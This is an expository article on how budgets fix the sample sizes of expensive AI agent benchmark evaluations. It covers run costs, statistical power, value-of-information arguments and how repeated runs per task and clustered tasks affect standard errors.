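# Sample sizes set by budget, and what sensitivity analysis can claim, in expensive evaluations of AI agents

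## Why cost fixes the sample size in long agent evaluations

An agentic evaluation measures how well an AI system does work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a software project or reproducing the results of a scientific paper. The system, called an agent, is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The agent works on a task until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that providers count to bill for a model's use), and a scorer then judges the result. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with their scorers, and a pass through it is one run on every task.

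*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 77 tasks. Each consists of a written instruction, an isolated computer that the agent operates through a command line, configuration settings and a program that checks the outcome. In one task, the agent has up to three hours to rebuild three Python libraries from empty stubs, and hidden tests measure how much of the job it got right.

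On a question-and-answer benchmark, the model receives one prompt and returns one answer, which the scorer compares with a key. An agent costs more to test because it often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run and can get trapped in loops, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) points out. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost per item of both kinds of test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most question-and-answer items cost less than two cents, while items on four agent benchmarks cost between $0.38 and $1.89, even though these are short agent tasks. One task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, costs about as much as 200 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

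### The statistics in one small example

Suppose an evaluator has $24,000 and can afford 80 runs at $300 each. That is enough to compare two agents on 20 tasks, with two runs per agent on each task. Repeated runs of the same task complicate the arithmetic, so we first consider a simpler plan with the same budget, in which each agent gets 40 runs, each on a different task drawn at random from a large pool.

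The first agent solves 24 of its 40 tasks, or 60%. This figure estimates the share it would solve across the whole pool, and another draw of 40 tasks would probably have produced a somewhat different one. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For a success rate p measured on n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 7.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 45% to 75%. If the evaluator repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

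The second agent solves 18 of 40, or 45%. The estimated gap is 15 points, with a standard error of 11 points because both rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +37 points. Because it includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The significance level is the false alarm rate the evaluator accepts, meaning the probability that the test reports a difference between two equally good agents.

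A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. If the agents' true success rates are 60% and 45%, a study with 40 runs each detects the difference only about 27% of the time. To reach 80%, the usual target, the evaluator needs roughly 170 runs per agent. At $300 a run, those 340 runs cost $102,000, whereas 340 observations on a question-and-answer test, at a cent each, would cost $3.40.

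Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, halving it means paying for four times as many runs. That is easy to afford on a cheap benchmark, but on an expensive one the evaluator usually sets the sample size by dividing the budget by the price of a run, before anyone has asked how small an effect that sample could detect.

### Where the money goes

The best-documented costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents through shared software and logs the cost of each run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000, at September 2025 token prices, on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports from the project's cost records that a run on the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost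 between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the scaffold.

The $40,000 also bought only one run per task for each configuration of model and scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the price of a statistically credible version, with eight runs per task, at about $320,000. That figure is simply eight times $40,000, and the article gives no power calculation to justify eight runs. Still, it shows how quickly repeated runs can exceed a research budget that a single pass already strains.

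Newer models have since replaced the ones those prices are for, but short tasks have not become much more expensive, and the large bills come from longer tasks. In June 2026, a pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for three leading models, again under $2 a run, according to public leaderboard figures cited in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

In PaperBench, an early case, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face reports that each attempt by an agent built on OpenAI's 2024 model o1 cost $400 in model fees, plus $66 for a second language model to grade it against a detailed rubric. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempt. OpenAI also released a reduced variant that skips executing the code, which halves the cost of the attempts and lowers the cost of grading to $10.

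Other benchmarks are expensive because the agent has to train models, which requires graphics processor (GPU) time that lower token prices don't make cheaper. In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past data-science competitions with 24 hours on a GPU for each, so one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Hugging Face prices a pass at $2,700 before model fees and about $5,500 with fees for a model of the o1 generation. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research-engineering problems and allows eight hours on one to six high-end GPUs for each, so a pass takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours.

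In the newest figures, from October 2026, a run cost $48.41 on average across the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested on their 77 three-hour tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 15, accounts for much of that average at $397.16 a run. The median model cost $18.83 a run, and the cheapest, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, cost $3.71. A single pass through the tasks with GPT-6 Astra cost about $30,581. Eight passes would cost roughly $245,000, not far from Hugging Face's estimate for repeating the whole 2025 leaderboard eight times. Li and colleagues used list prices with no discount for cached text, so an actual invoice could be lower.

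| Benchmark | Models and prices | Tasks | One pass with one agent | Per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| RE-Bench, GPU time only | 2026 GPU prices | 7 | $140–840 | $20–120 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-bench | o1 generation | 75 | about $5,500 | about $73 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | o1 generation | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 | Hugging Face |
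| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | October 2026 | 77 | $285–30,581 | $3.71–397 | Li and colleagues |

The cost of a run grows faster than its length, because at every step the agent's software sends the model the run's entire, growing history. In the data of Li and colleagues, the first hour of a run accounted for 18% of spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved, so the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. The sample size, however, depends on the cost per run, because a failed run is still an observation, and an evaluator who left out the failures would no longer be measuring a success rate.

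### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

The obvious remedy is to run fewer tasks, and this works well on question-and-answer benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an error of about 2%.

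Ndzomga tried the idea on eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task that all agents solve, or that none do, can't distinguish between them. Under a simple model of test results, the information in a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it, so it peaks when half of them succeed. On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction of about 1.8 to 3.3 times (Hugging Face gives it as 2 to 3.5). The smaller sets preserved the ranking of agents but were less reliable for predicting their absolute scores. When a new agent used an unfamiliar scaffold, the best subsets explained 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% when earlier data included agents of the same kind.

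The gap between a factor of 100 and a factor of 3 is partly due to the benchmarks' starting sizes. After its reduction, MMLU still has 100 questions, more than the full Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) or CORE-Bench Hard (45). Cutting either of those a hundredfold would leave less than one task. Agent results also depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so a subset chosen using earlier agents has to work for new models and new scaffolds. Most of the records contain only one attempt per task, which makes the pass rates used to choose the subset noisy. Each remaining task also costs as much to run as before, unless early stopping shortens it. In tests by Shi and colleagues, early stopping cut 13% to 26% of an agent's steps.

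Later work has exceeded the threefold saving by using more information from earlier agents. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, trained a statistical model on the step-by-step records of previous agents. They could then run a new agent on 10% of the tasks and estimate its full score with an average error of about 4 points across four software benchmarks. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, used only five random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and predicted the official score with an average error of 6.3 points. That is about half the 13.9-point error from guessing that a new system would match the average of the old ones.

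These savings depend on an archive of earlier results. Johnson and Helm had complete records for 107 earlier systems on the same tasks; with only 20 systems, the error from five tasks rose to 8.1 points. An evaluator with new, hours-long tasks has no such archive and would have to pay to build one. Running 20 reference agents on 20 tasks at $300 a run would cost $120,000, five times the budget in the example above. The remaining average error of 4 to 6 points is tolerable for placing a system on a leaderboard, but it can exceed the difference between two versions of one agent.

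Song and colleagues predict a model's score on an agent benchmark without running the agent. They use about 100 well-chosen question-and-answer items, for less than 1% of the cost, and their average error was under 4 points across 14 models. This helps with choosing among models but not with comparing two scaffolds built around the same model, because both would receive the same prediction.

### Money, tasks and experts

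The price of a run determines the sample size for GPT-6 Astra on three-hour tasks. On other benchmarks, the supply of tasks runs out first. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built tasks in which an agent does original machine-learning research. They began with 1,387 recent conference papers, used a language model and simple filters to narrow these to 90, examined the 90 by hand, and turned five into tasks. For each task, they had to remove the paper's method from the published code, confirm that restoring it reproduced the original result, and check that the remaining files gave no hint of the solution. They note that comparable benchmarks have two to seven tasks.

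More money would not have changed the number of tasks. Hugging Face puts 15 runs on ResearchGym at $1,260 at most, so $24,000 would pay for about 285 runs, or 57 attempts at each of the five tasks. The evaluator would learn a lot about those five tasks but very little about how the agent performs on others. Automating task creation can ease this limit. Li and colleagues produced 30 of their tasks by showing the agent examples of how a working scientific or engineering program behaves and asking it to rebuild the program. The method suits tasks where a reference program already exists and a machine can check the copy.

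Expert time can limit the sample size even when money and tasks are plentiful. Specialists select and verify the tasks, as they did for ResearchGym, and they produce the human results that evaluators compare with an agent's. RE-Bench's human baseline took 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours. Expert time is most limiting when a specialist has to read the output because no program can score it. If three qualified people can each grade ten research reports, and every report needs one reader, the study is limited to 30 graded runs, even if the budget would cover more.

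## When a budget limit justifies a sample size

A limited budget can explain why an evaluation has only 80 runs, but not why 80 runs were worth paying for. In *Sample Size Justification* (2022), the psychologist Lakens accepts limited money, time or access as a legitimate reason for a sample size, provided the researcher works out how many observations the available resources allow and then asks whether that many are worth collecting. He calls this a resource-constraint justification.

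Lakens lists five other justifications. A researcher may have measured almost the whole population. One pass through SWE-bench Verified measures all of it if the question concerns only its 500 tasks, although a second pass could still give a different score. A researcher who plans for precision chooses the width of the confidence interval and calculates the sample size needed to achieve it. Estimating one agent's success rate to within 10 points either way takes about 96 runs if the rate is near 50%, because (1.96 × 0.5/0.1)² ≈ 96, and at $300 a run that costs about $29,000. An a-priori power analysis calculates the sample size needed to detect a chosen effect, as in the earlier calculation that gave 170 runs per agent for a 15-point gap. Some researchers follow a heuristic, such as three runs per task because other papers used three. Others have no justification, and Lakens wants them to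 say so.

The categories overlap, and Lakens treats resource limits as at least a secondary reason for the sample size in every study, since nobody has unlimited resources. A researcher planning for precision or power first decides what the study should achieve and then works out the cost, while a researcher with a fixed budget starts from the cost and still has to work out what the study can achieve.

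### From an affordable study to a worthwhile one

The running example is the full 80-run plan from the previous section, in which two agents attempt the same 20 tasks twice each for $24,000. The argument for going ahead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The budget allows 80 runs.
2. Eighty runs would reduce a particular error by a particular amount.
3. That reduction is worth $24,000, given what else the money could buy.
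4. So the evaluator should run the study.

"We could afford only 80 runs" states only premise 1, and it could also be true of a study that could not change anyone's mind. Premise 2 is a statistical claim that depends on the design and on how much the results vary. Premise 3 depends on what people will do with the answer. An evaluator can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion, either by not spending the money or by asking a question that can be answered with 80 runs.

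Premise 1 is also partly the result of a choice. Lakens observes that researchers rarely spend everything they have on a single study. Somebody decided to spend $24,000 on this question rather than $10,000 or $100,000, and that decision already reflects a view of what the answer is worth.

### What a set of runs is worth

The value of information is how much the data can be expected to improve a decision. If this value exceeds the cost of the data, premise 3 holds, at least when the money has no better use.

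Suppose a company is choosing one of the two agents for 2,000 jobs, and each completed job is worth $500. One agent would complete 60% of the jobs and the other 45%, but the company does not know which is which. Choosing the worse agent would mean 300 fewer completed jobs, a loss of $150,000. A guess is wrong half the time, so the expected loss from guessing is $75,000.

Now suppose the company tests each agent on 40 randomly drawn tasks, the simpler plan from the previous section, and chooses whichever scores higher. The estimated gap has a standard error of 11 points, so a true gap of 15 points is 1.36 standard errors above zero, and the better agent scores higher in about 91% of such studies. The study costs $24,000 and reduces the expected loss by about $62,000, to about $13,000.

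The significance test would detect the same gap only 27% of the time, because it also limits false alarms. A company that must pick one of the agents loses nothing by choosing either one if they are equally good.

| Runs per agent | Cost | Chance of choosing the better agent | Expected gain over guessing | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6,000 | 75% | $38,000 | $32,000 |
| 20 | $12,000 | 83% | $50,000 | $38,000 |
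| 40 | $24,000 | 91% | $62,000 | $38,000 |
| 80 | $48,000 | 97% | $71,000 | $23,000 |
| 170 | $102,000 | 99.7% | $75,000 | −$27,000 |

The study with 170 runs per agent, the one with the conventional 80% power, is the only one in the table that costs more than it gains. The study with 40 runs per agent costs $24,000. With the same budget and sample size but 500 jobs at stake instead of 2,000, its gain falls to about $15,500, less than the study costs.

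The table assumes that the company knows the size of the gap, which it wouldn't. If the true rates were 55% and 50%, a mistake would cost only $50,000, the higher scorer would be the better agent about 67% of the time, and the study would be worth less than $9,000. A full calculation weights each possible gap by how likely it is. Lakens calls such calculations notoriously difficult, and they are uncommon. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, names two obstacles. The researcher has to express the value of the results and the cost of the study on the same scale, and state formally how uncertain everyone is beforehand. He still prefers this to the usual practice of treating one guess about the effect as correct.

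### Lakens's five points

Most published evaluations don't inform a specific company's pending decision, so nobody can estimate what the answer is worth in dollars. When researchers justify a sample size by their limited resources, Lakens recommends that they address five points, which together serve much of the purpose of premises 2 and 3.

He starts with a future meta-analysis, which pools the results of several similar studies. A small study can be worth running as a contribution to one, provided the researchers share the data where others can find them and somebody is reasonably likely to do the pooling. The second condition is hard for agent evaluations to meet, because developers replace models within months and a later study will often test a different pair of agents. Pooling is more likely if another laboratory has already agreed to run the same two agents on comparable tasks.

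Researchers should also state whether someone will make a decision regardless of how much data there is. If so, even a few runs will reduce the error rate of a sensible decision process, as they did for the company, and researchers then have to judge whether the reduction justifies the cost of the runs. For this situation, Lakens suggests a compromise power analysis, which sets the rates of false alarms and missed effects together, according to how serious each mistake would be.

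The critical effect is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. With 40 runs per agent on different tasks, it is about 22 points. If nobody expects a gap that large, Lakens advises against basing the interpretation on p-values. The interpretation then depends on the estimate and its interval.

Researchers also need to justify the width of that interval by explaining what such an uncertain estimate is useful for. Lakens suggests imagining that there is no true difference and working out which differences the interval would exclude. In his example from psychology, a study with 15 people in each group could exclude only effects so large that people would probably have noticed them already. The 40-run plan could exclude gaps of more than about 22 points. That could be new information about two agents that nobody has compared, but if they are two versions of one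 agent, the developer may well have known it beforehand.

Finally, Lakens asks for a sensitivity power analysis, which shows how large a true effect must be for the design to detect it with, say, 80%, 90% or 95% power. With the 40-run plan, 80% power requires a true gap of about 30 points.

### Whether a study can be too small

In medicine, many reviewers consider a trial with less than 80% power wasteful and, because it exposes patients to risk, unethical. *The continuing unethical conduct of underpowered clinical trials* (Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin, 2002) allows only two exceptions. The first is a trial for a rare disease, if the investigators document a plan to combine its results with those of similar trials. The second is an early-phase trial with adequate power for some purpose other than comparing randomised treatments. In both cases, the investigators must tell participants that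 the trial may contribute only indirectly to future care. Halpern and his colleagues reason that if a trial narrows a confidence interval but leaves it compatible with both a positive and a negative result, the gain is generally too small to justify the burden on patients. CTSpedia, a wiki on clinical research that mostly argues the opposite side, quotes this argument at length.

An agent run puts no patient at risk, so for agent evaluations the criticism is mainly about wasted money, computing time and expert graders' hours. The point about intervals still applies fully. An interval from −7 to +37 points, like the one in the earlier example, leaves open which agent is better.

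Bacchetti replies that the argument wrongly assumes a threshold, such as 80% power, below which a study is worthless. Power, precision and most other measures of a study's value rise steeply at first and then flatten, so a study of half the size keeps more than half the value. In the company's table, for example, going from 40 runs per agent to 20 keeps about 80% of the gain. The burden on participants rises in proportion to their number, so the ratio of value to burden gets worse as a trial grows. Bacchetti concludes that if the larger trial is acceptable, nobody can condemn the smaller one as too small.

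*Simple, Defensible Sample Sizes Based on Cost Efficiency* (Bacchetti, McCulloch and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a new treatment for a condition from which 40% of patients recover unaided. A trial with 97 patients per group costs $200,000, and one with 388 per group costs $1 million. If the treatment raises recovery to 50%, the smaller trial has 29% power and the larger one 80%. Suppose that 100,000 future patients will get the treatment if the trial succeeds, and that there is a one-in-four chance that it works this well. The smaller trial then yields 717 expected cures at $279 each, and the larger one 2,002 at $500 each. A funder willing to pay $500 per cure for the larger trial therefore has little reason to reject the smaller one for its low power.

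That answers the charge that the small trial is worthless, but it doesn't make the small trial the better choice. The extra $800,000 buys 1,285 more expected cures, at about $620 each, and a funder who values a cure at $1,000 should pay for them. In a comment published with the paper, Richard Simon argued more generally that a sponsor should maximise value within its resources, not the ratio of value to cost. Peter Müller and Gary Rosner wondered whether any study would be too small to pass the test. James Hanley and Stan Shapiro feared that investigators would use it to avoid unpleasant facts about sample sizes. Bacchetti and colleagues replied that they call their sample sizes acceptable, not optimal, and that larger studies can also be justified. They added that if a study's resources are already settled, the investigators should do the best they can with them.

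The paper offers two rules for researchers who can still choose their budget, and both require only cost figures. One is to pick the sample size with the lowest average cost per observation. When a study has set-up costs and a constant price per observation, that average falls until some barrier makes the next observation more expensive. Under this rule, an evaluator would use all the ready-made tasks and stop at the point where new ones have to be built.

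The other rule is to minimise total cost divided by the square root of the sample size, because precision improves with that square root. With fixed costs F and a price c per observation, this ratio is (F + cn)/√n. It is smallest at n = F/c, where the evaluator spends as much on observations as on set-up. If preparing the tasks and software cost $24,000 and each run costs $300, the rule gives 80 runs. If the evaluator used an existing benchmark and spent only $3,000 on set-up, it gives 10 runs, or five per agent. Bacchetti and colleagues recommend this rule mainly for studies of questions about which little is known. The second case shows why Müller and Rosner were uneasy, since five runs per agent may be a good return on $6,000 but are too few to tell two similar agents apart.

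The claim that value always flattens also has an exception, which Bacchetti and colleagues acknowledge, when people already lean strongly towards one choice. Suppose the company is 80% sure that agent B is the one with the 60% success rate. If each agent gets one run, and A succeeds while B fails, the company's confidence in B falls only to 69%. If the same happens in a second run, it is still 54%. No result from one or two runs each could change the company's choice, so a study that small is worth nothing to it. With three runs each, the choice would change if A succeeded every time and B failed every time. Economists have studied this pattern since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that if the first small amount of information has no value, useful information must show increasing returns over some range. How common this is depends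 on how one measures an amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds diminishing returns everywhere under one natural measure and almost never under another.

A remaining objection is that small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, which distorts later meta-analyses. CTSpedia replies that a team can register its study and publish whatever the result, and shouldn't be condemned for what others do. That is fair to the careful team, but it gives a funder no reason to expect that most small studies will be registered and published regardless of outcome.

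### The sample size samba

If reviewers require 80% power, an evaluator whose budget has already set the sample size can reach that figure by raising the assumed gap between the agents. Suppose the evaluator has 40 runs per agent, each on a different task, and expects the better agent to succeed 60% of the time. Power is 27% for an assumed gap of 15 points, 45% for 20 points, 64% for 25, and just over 80% for 30. The evaluator then writes in the proposal that they expect a 30-point gap and that 40 runs per agent give 80% power to detect it.

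Kenneth Schulz and David Grimes named this practice the "sample size samba". The arithmetic is correct, but a reader will take the 30 points for a prediction about the agents, or for the smallest gap that matters, when the evaluator derived it from the $24,000. Bacchetti blames the convention more than the researchers, because reviewers who reject budget-based justifications push them to hide the real reason for their sample size.

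It is hard to count how often researchers back-fit an effect size to a sample size they have already chosen, because a back-fitted effect size looks the same on paper as one chosen in good faith. *A Multi-faceted Mess* (Beribisky, Alter and Cribbie, 2025) reviewed 443 power analyses in leading psychology journals from 2016 and 2017 and found that researchers rarely justified the effect size as the smallest one that would be meaningful. Many of those effect sizes could therefore have been back-fitted, but the review doesn't prove that any were.

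The evaluator can use the same equation honestly by stating the budget, deriving the 80 runs from it and reporting that the design has 80% power to detect a gap of about 30 points, without claiming to expect a gap that large. Some health economists object even to this. Healthcare Economist, a blog, quotes a description of common practice, in which researchers estimate the grant, subtract fixed costs, divide by the cost of each additional patient and solve for the effect detectable with 80% power. The blog lists this under "The Wrong Way" because nobody compares the cost of the data with their value. Stating the budget corrects the false impression about where the 30 points came from, but the evaluator still has to argue that a study with that sensitivity is worth $24,000.

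### Making a budget claim checkable

The phrase "budget constraints" in a methods section could describe almost any study. Beribisky and colleagues defend collecting the largest feasible sample as a planning strategy in its own right, but they expect researchers to report the cost, access and risk constraints that determined its size. For an agent evaluation, readers can use four facts to check whether the budget limited the sample size.

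The evaluator should report the total budget together with the cost of a run, so that the reader can work out how many runs the budget covers. For example, $24,000 at $300 a run covers 80 runs. If the evaluator reports only 60, the reader can ask whether the cost rose or 20 runs are missing. The evaluator should also specify whether the $300 covers only model fees or also computing time and grading, and whether it comes from a pilot or from price lists.

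The date of the budget matters because an evaluator could stop once a result is significant and then claim the money ran out. Testing for a difference after every 16 runs and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14% over five tests. If the evaluator stopped at run 48, the report would look the same as if 48 runs had been planned. A budget record dated before the first run rules this out.

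The last fact is what the evaluator gave up. "We could afford only 80 runs" is true only of particular agents on particular tasks. At the $3.71 a run that Li and colleagues reported for Hunyuan hy4, $24,000 would pay for nearly 6,500 runs. In the running example, the same money would also have covered 40 tasks with one run per agent on each, and adding a third agent to the original plan would have brought the total to $36,000. If the report lists these alternatives, a reader who thinks the evaluator chose badly can say which would have been better.

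## What the sample size counts: tasks, repeated runs and raters

The 80 runs in the running example cover only 20 tasks, with each agent attempting every task twice, so they are not 80 independent observations. The evaluator usually learns less from the second attempt than from the first. An agent that fails because it doesn't understand a certain file format will probably fail again for the same reason, and the second run costs another $300.

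In *CONTRACTBENCH*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can pass on expiring links and signed tokens without damaging them. They ran each model three times on each of 33 tasks and reported a sample size of 99 per model. Where they checked repeated runs, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 86.6% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, succeeded in 77 of its 99 runs. If the 99 runs were independent, the standard error would be 4.2 percentage points. If all three runs on every task had ended the same way, there would be only 33 independent observations and the standard error would be 7.2 points. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the correct figure is between the two, probably closer to 7.2.

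### Variation between tasks and within a task

An agent's chance of success on a task is the share of attempts that would succeed if it repeated the task indefinitely. The between-task variance measures how much this chance differs across tasks. The within-task variance measures how much the outcome differs when the agent repeats the same task. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the within-task variance is the average of x(1 − x) over the tasks, where x is the agent's chance of success on each task.

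Suppose the evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large pool and gives the agent K runs on each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the variance of the average score is

variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n

and the standard error is its square root. Averaging K runs on one task divides the within-task variance by K, because the luck of the individual runs partly cancels out. It does nothing to the difficulty of the task, which is the same in all K runs. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks then divides both parts by n.

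In the running example, we assume that an agent's chance of success varies across tasks and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. With 20 tasks and two runs on each, the variance of one agent's score is (1/12 + 1/12)/20 = 1/120, which gives a standard error of 9.1 percentage points.

If an evaluator treats the agent's 40 runs as independent observations, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points. This is too small because it divides the between-task variance by 40, although the agent attempted only 20 tasks. The error grows with the number of repeats per task. With ten runs on each of four tasks, the same formula would still give 7.9 points, but the correct standard error would be 15.8.

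Other fields have known about this mistake for decades. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Hurlbert's name for it, "sacrificial pseudoreplication", and the correction that Kish introduced for surveys. Kish's design effect is 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of runs per task and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. In the running example, ρ is 1/3 and the design effect is 4/3, so one agent's 40 runs are equivalent to 30 independent runs. Repeating the same 20 tasks more times could not raise that number above 60.

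*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends the intraclass correlation as a measure of how consistently an agent behaves. Few agent studies report it, but readers can sometimes work it out from other figures. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment with five runs on each of 15 tasks. Intervals that allowed for the shared tasks were about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated every attempt as independent. This implies a design effect of about 1.5², or 2.25, and an intraclass correlation of about 0.3, close to the 1/3 assumed here. The 75 attempts in each condition therefore gave about as much information as 33 independent attempts.

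Tasks can also be related, for example when a benchmark takes several software bugs from one project. Miller calls such groups clusters and gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. In an agent benchmark with 20 tasks from four projects, the effective sample size could be closer to 4 than to 20.

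### These tasks or tasks like them

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. When an evaluator reports that an agent succeeds 60% of the time, the estimand could be its success rate on the 20 tasks in the study or on the wider population of tasks they represent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat these as separate goals, because unlimited runs on the same tasks would remove all uncertainty about the agent's success rate on those tasks but leave some about its success rate on unseen tasks.

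For the fixed set of tasks, the between-task variance drops out. The tasks differ in difficulty, but another evaluator who repeated the study would use the same ones, so only the luck of the individual runs would change:

variance for fixed tasks = within-task variance / (n × K)

One agent's score in the running example then has a standard error of 6.5 points instead of 9.1. The pooled figure of 7.9 is too small for estimating the score on the wider population of tasks and too large for the score on the 20 tasks alone.

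The gap between the estimands is wider when an agent behaves consistently. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Based on the variation within tasks, the score from one session of 512 runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, while the pooled formula gives 1.75. The within-task variance was about a third of the total. If the 128 tasks were independent draws from a wider population, this implies a standard error of about 3.0 points for that population, three times the figure for the fixed tasks.

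The right figure depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a change to the scaffold raised the score on a benchmark can treat the tasks as fixed. Someone who claims that one agent is better at replicating papers needs the larger error, because the claim extends to papers outside the benchmark. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), a study in which agents write software libraries for other agents to use, reports a score of 48.9 for libraries written by Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from 48.0 to 49.9. The paper notes that its intervals cover reruns of the same 15 tasks, not other kinds of library. That interval would greatly understate the uncertainty about library design in general.

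Treating benchmark tasks as a random sample is open to objection, because authors choose tasks that they can build and check, and the wider population of tasks may be hard to describe. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that independent draws are an assumption and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another, and the first task makes up three quarters of the work. The agent's overall success rate is therefore 35%, but a benchmark that weighted the tasks equally would give 50%, however many runs it included.

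The objection is a good reason to describe the population carefully, but it doesn't justify using the smaller standard error for a broad claim. An evaluator who leaves out the between-task variance and still generalises is assuming that other tasks would give the same average. The larger standard error at least includes the uncertainty that would remain if the tasks had been selected fairly.

### The error of the gap between two agents

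Both agents in the running example attempt the same tasks, which helps the comparison. If a task is hard for both, it lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. The between-task variance that matters is therefore that of the gap itself, meaning how much one agent's advantage differs from task to task. Miller gives it as

between-task variance of the gap = variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance

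where the covariance measures how far the two agents find the same tasks hard. If their success chances have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is half of 1/12, or 1/24, and the variance of the gap is 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12. (Miller's paper gives 1/9 under the same assumptions, which is an arithmetic slip.)

Each agent also contributes a within-task variance of 1/6, which averaging over two runs reduces to 1/12. For the wider population, the variance of the gap is (1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12)/20 = 1/80, and its standard error is 11.2 points. For the fixed 20 tasks, the first 1/12 drops out, so the variance is (1/12 + 1/12)/20 = 1/120 and the standard error is 9.1 points.

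| Standard error, in points | Wider population of tasks | These 20 tasks only | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's score | 9.1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Gap between the agents | 11.2 | 9.1 | 11.2 |

The pooled calculation happens to give the right standard error for the gap in the wider population. It treats the two runs per task as independent, which makes the standard error too small, and ignores that the agents share their tasks, which makes it too large. These two effects cancel exactly with two runs per task and a correlation of 0.5. If the same 80 runs were spread over ten tasks, with four runs per agent on each, the pooled figure would stay at 11.2 but the correct one would rise to 12.9.

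With the same scores as before, 60% and 45%, the 95% interval for the gap is again about −7 to +37 points for the wider population, but −3 to +33 for the 20 tasks alone. Both intervals include zero, and both are slightly too narrow because the evaluator has to estimate the variances from the data. For the wider population, the usual adjustment with 20 tasks is to multiply the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the general formulas for clustered data need about 50 clusters. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%.

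### Ten passes through 500 tasks

The within-task variance of 1/6 is an assumption, but researchers have measured how much agent scores change between repeats. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings for each model (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

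The gap between an agent's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation across passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A developer who published a single pass could therefore report an improvement of two or three points for an agent that had not changed.

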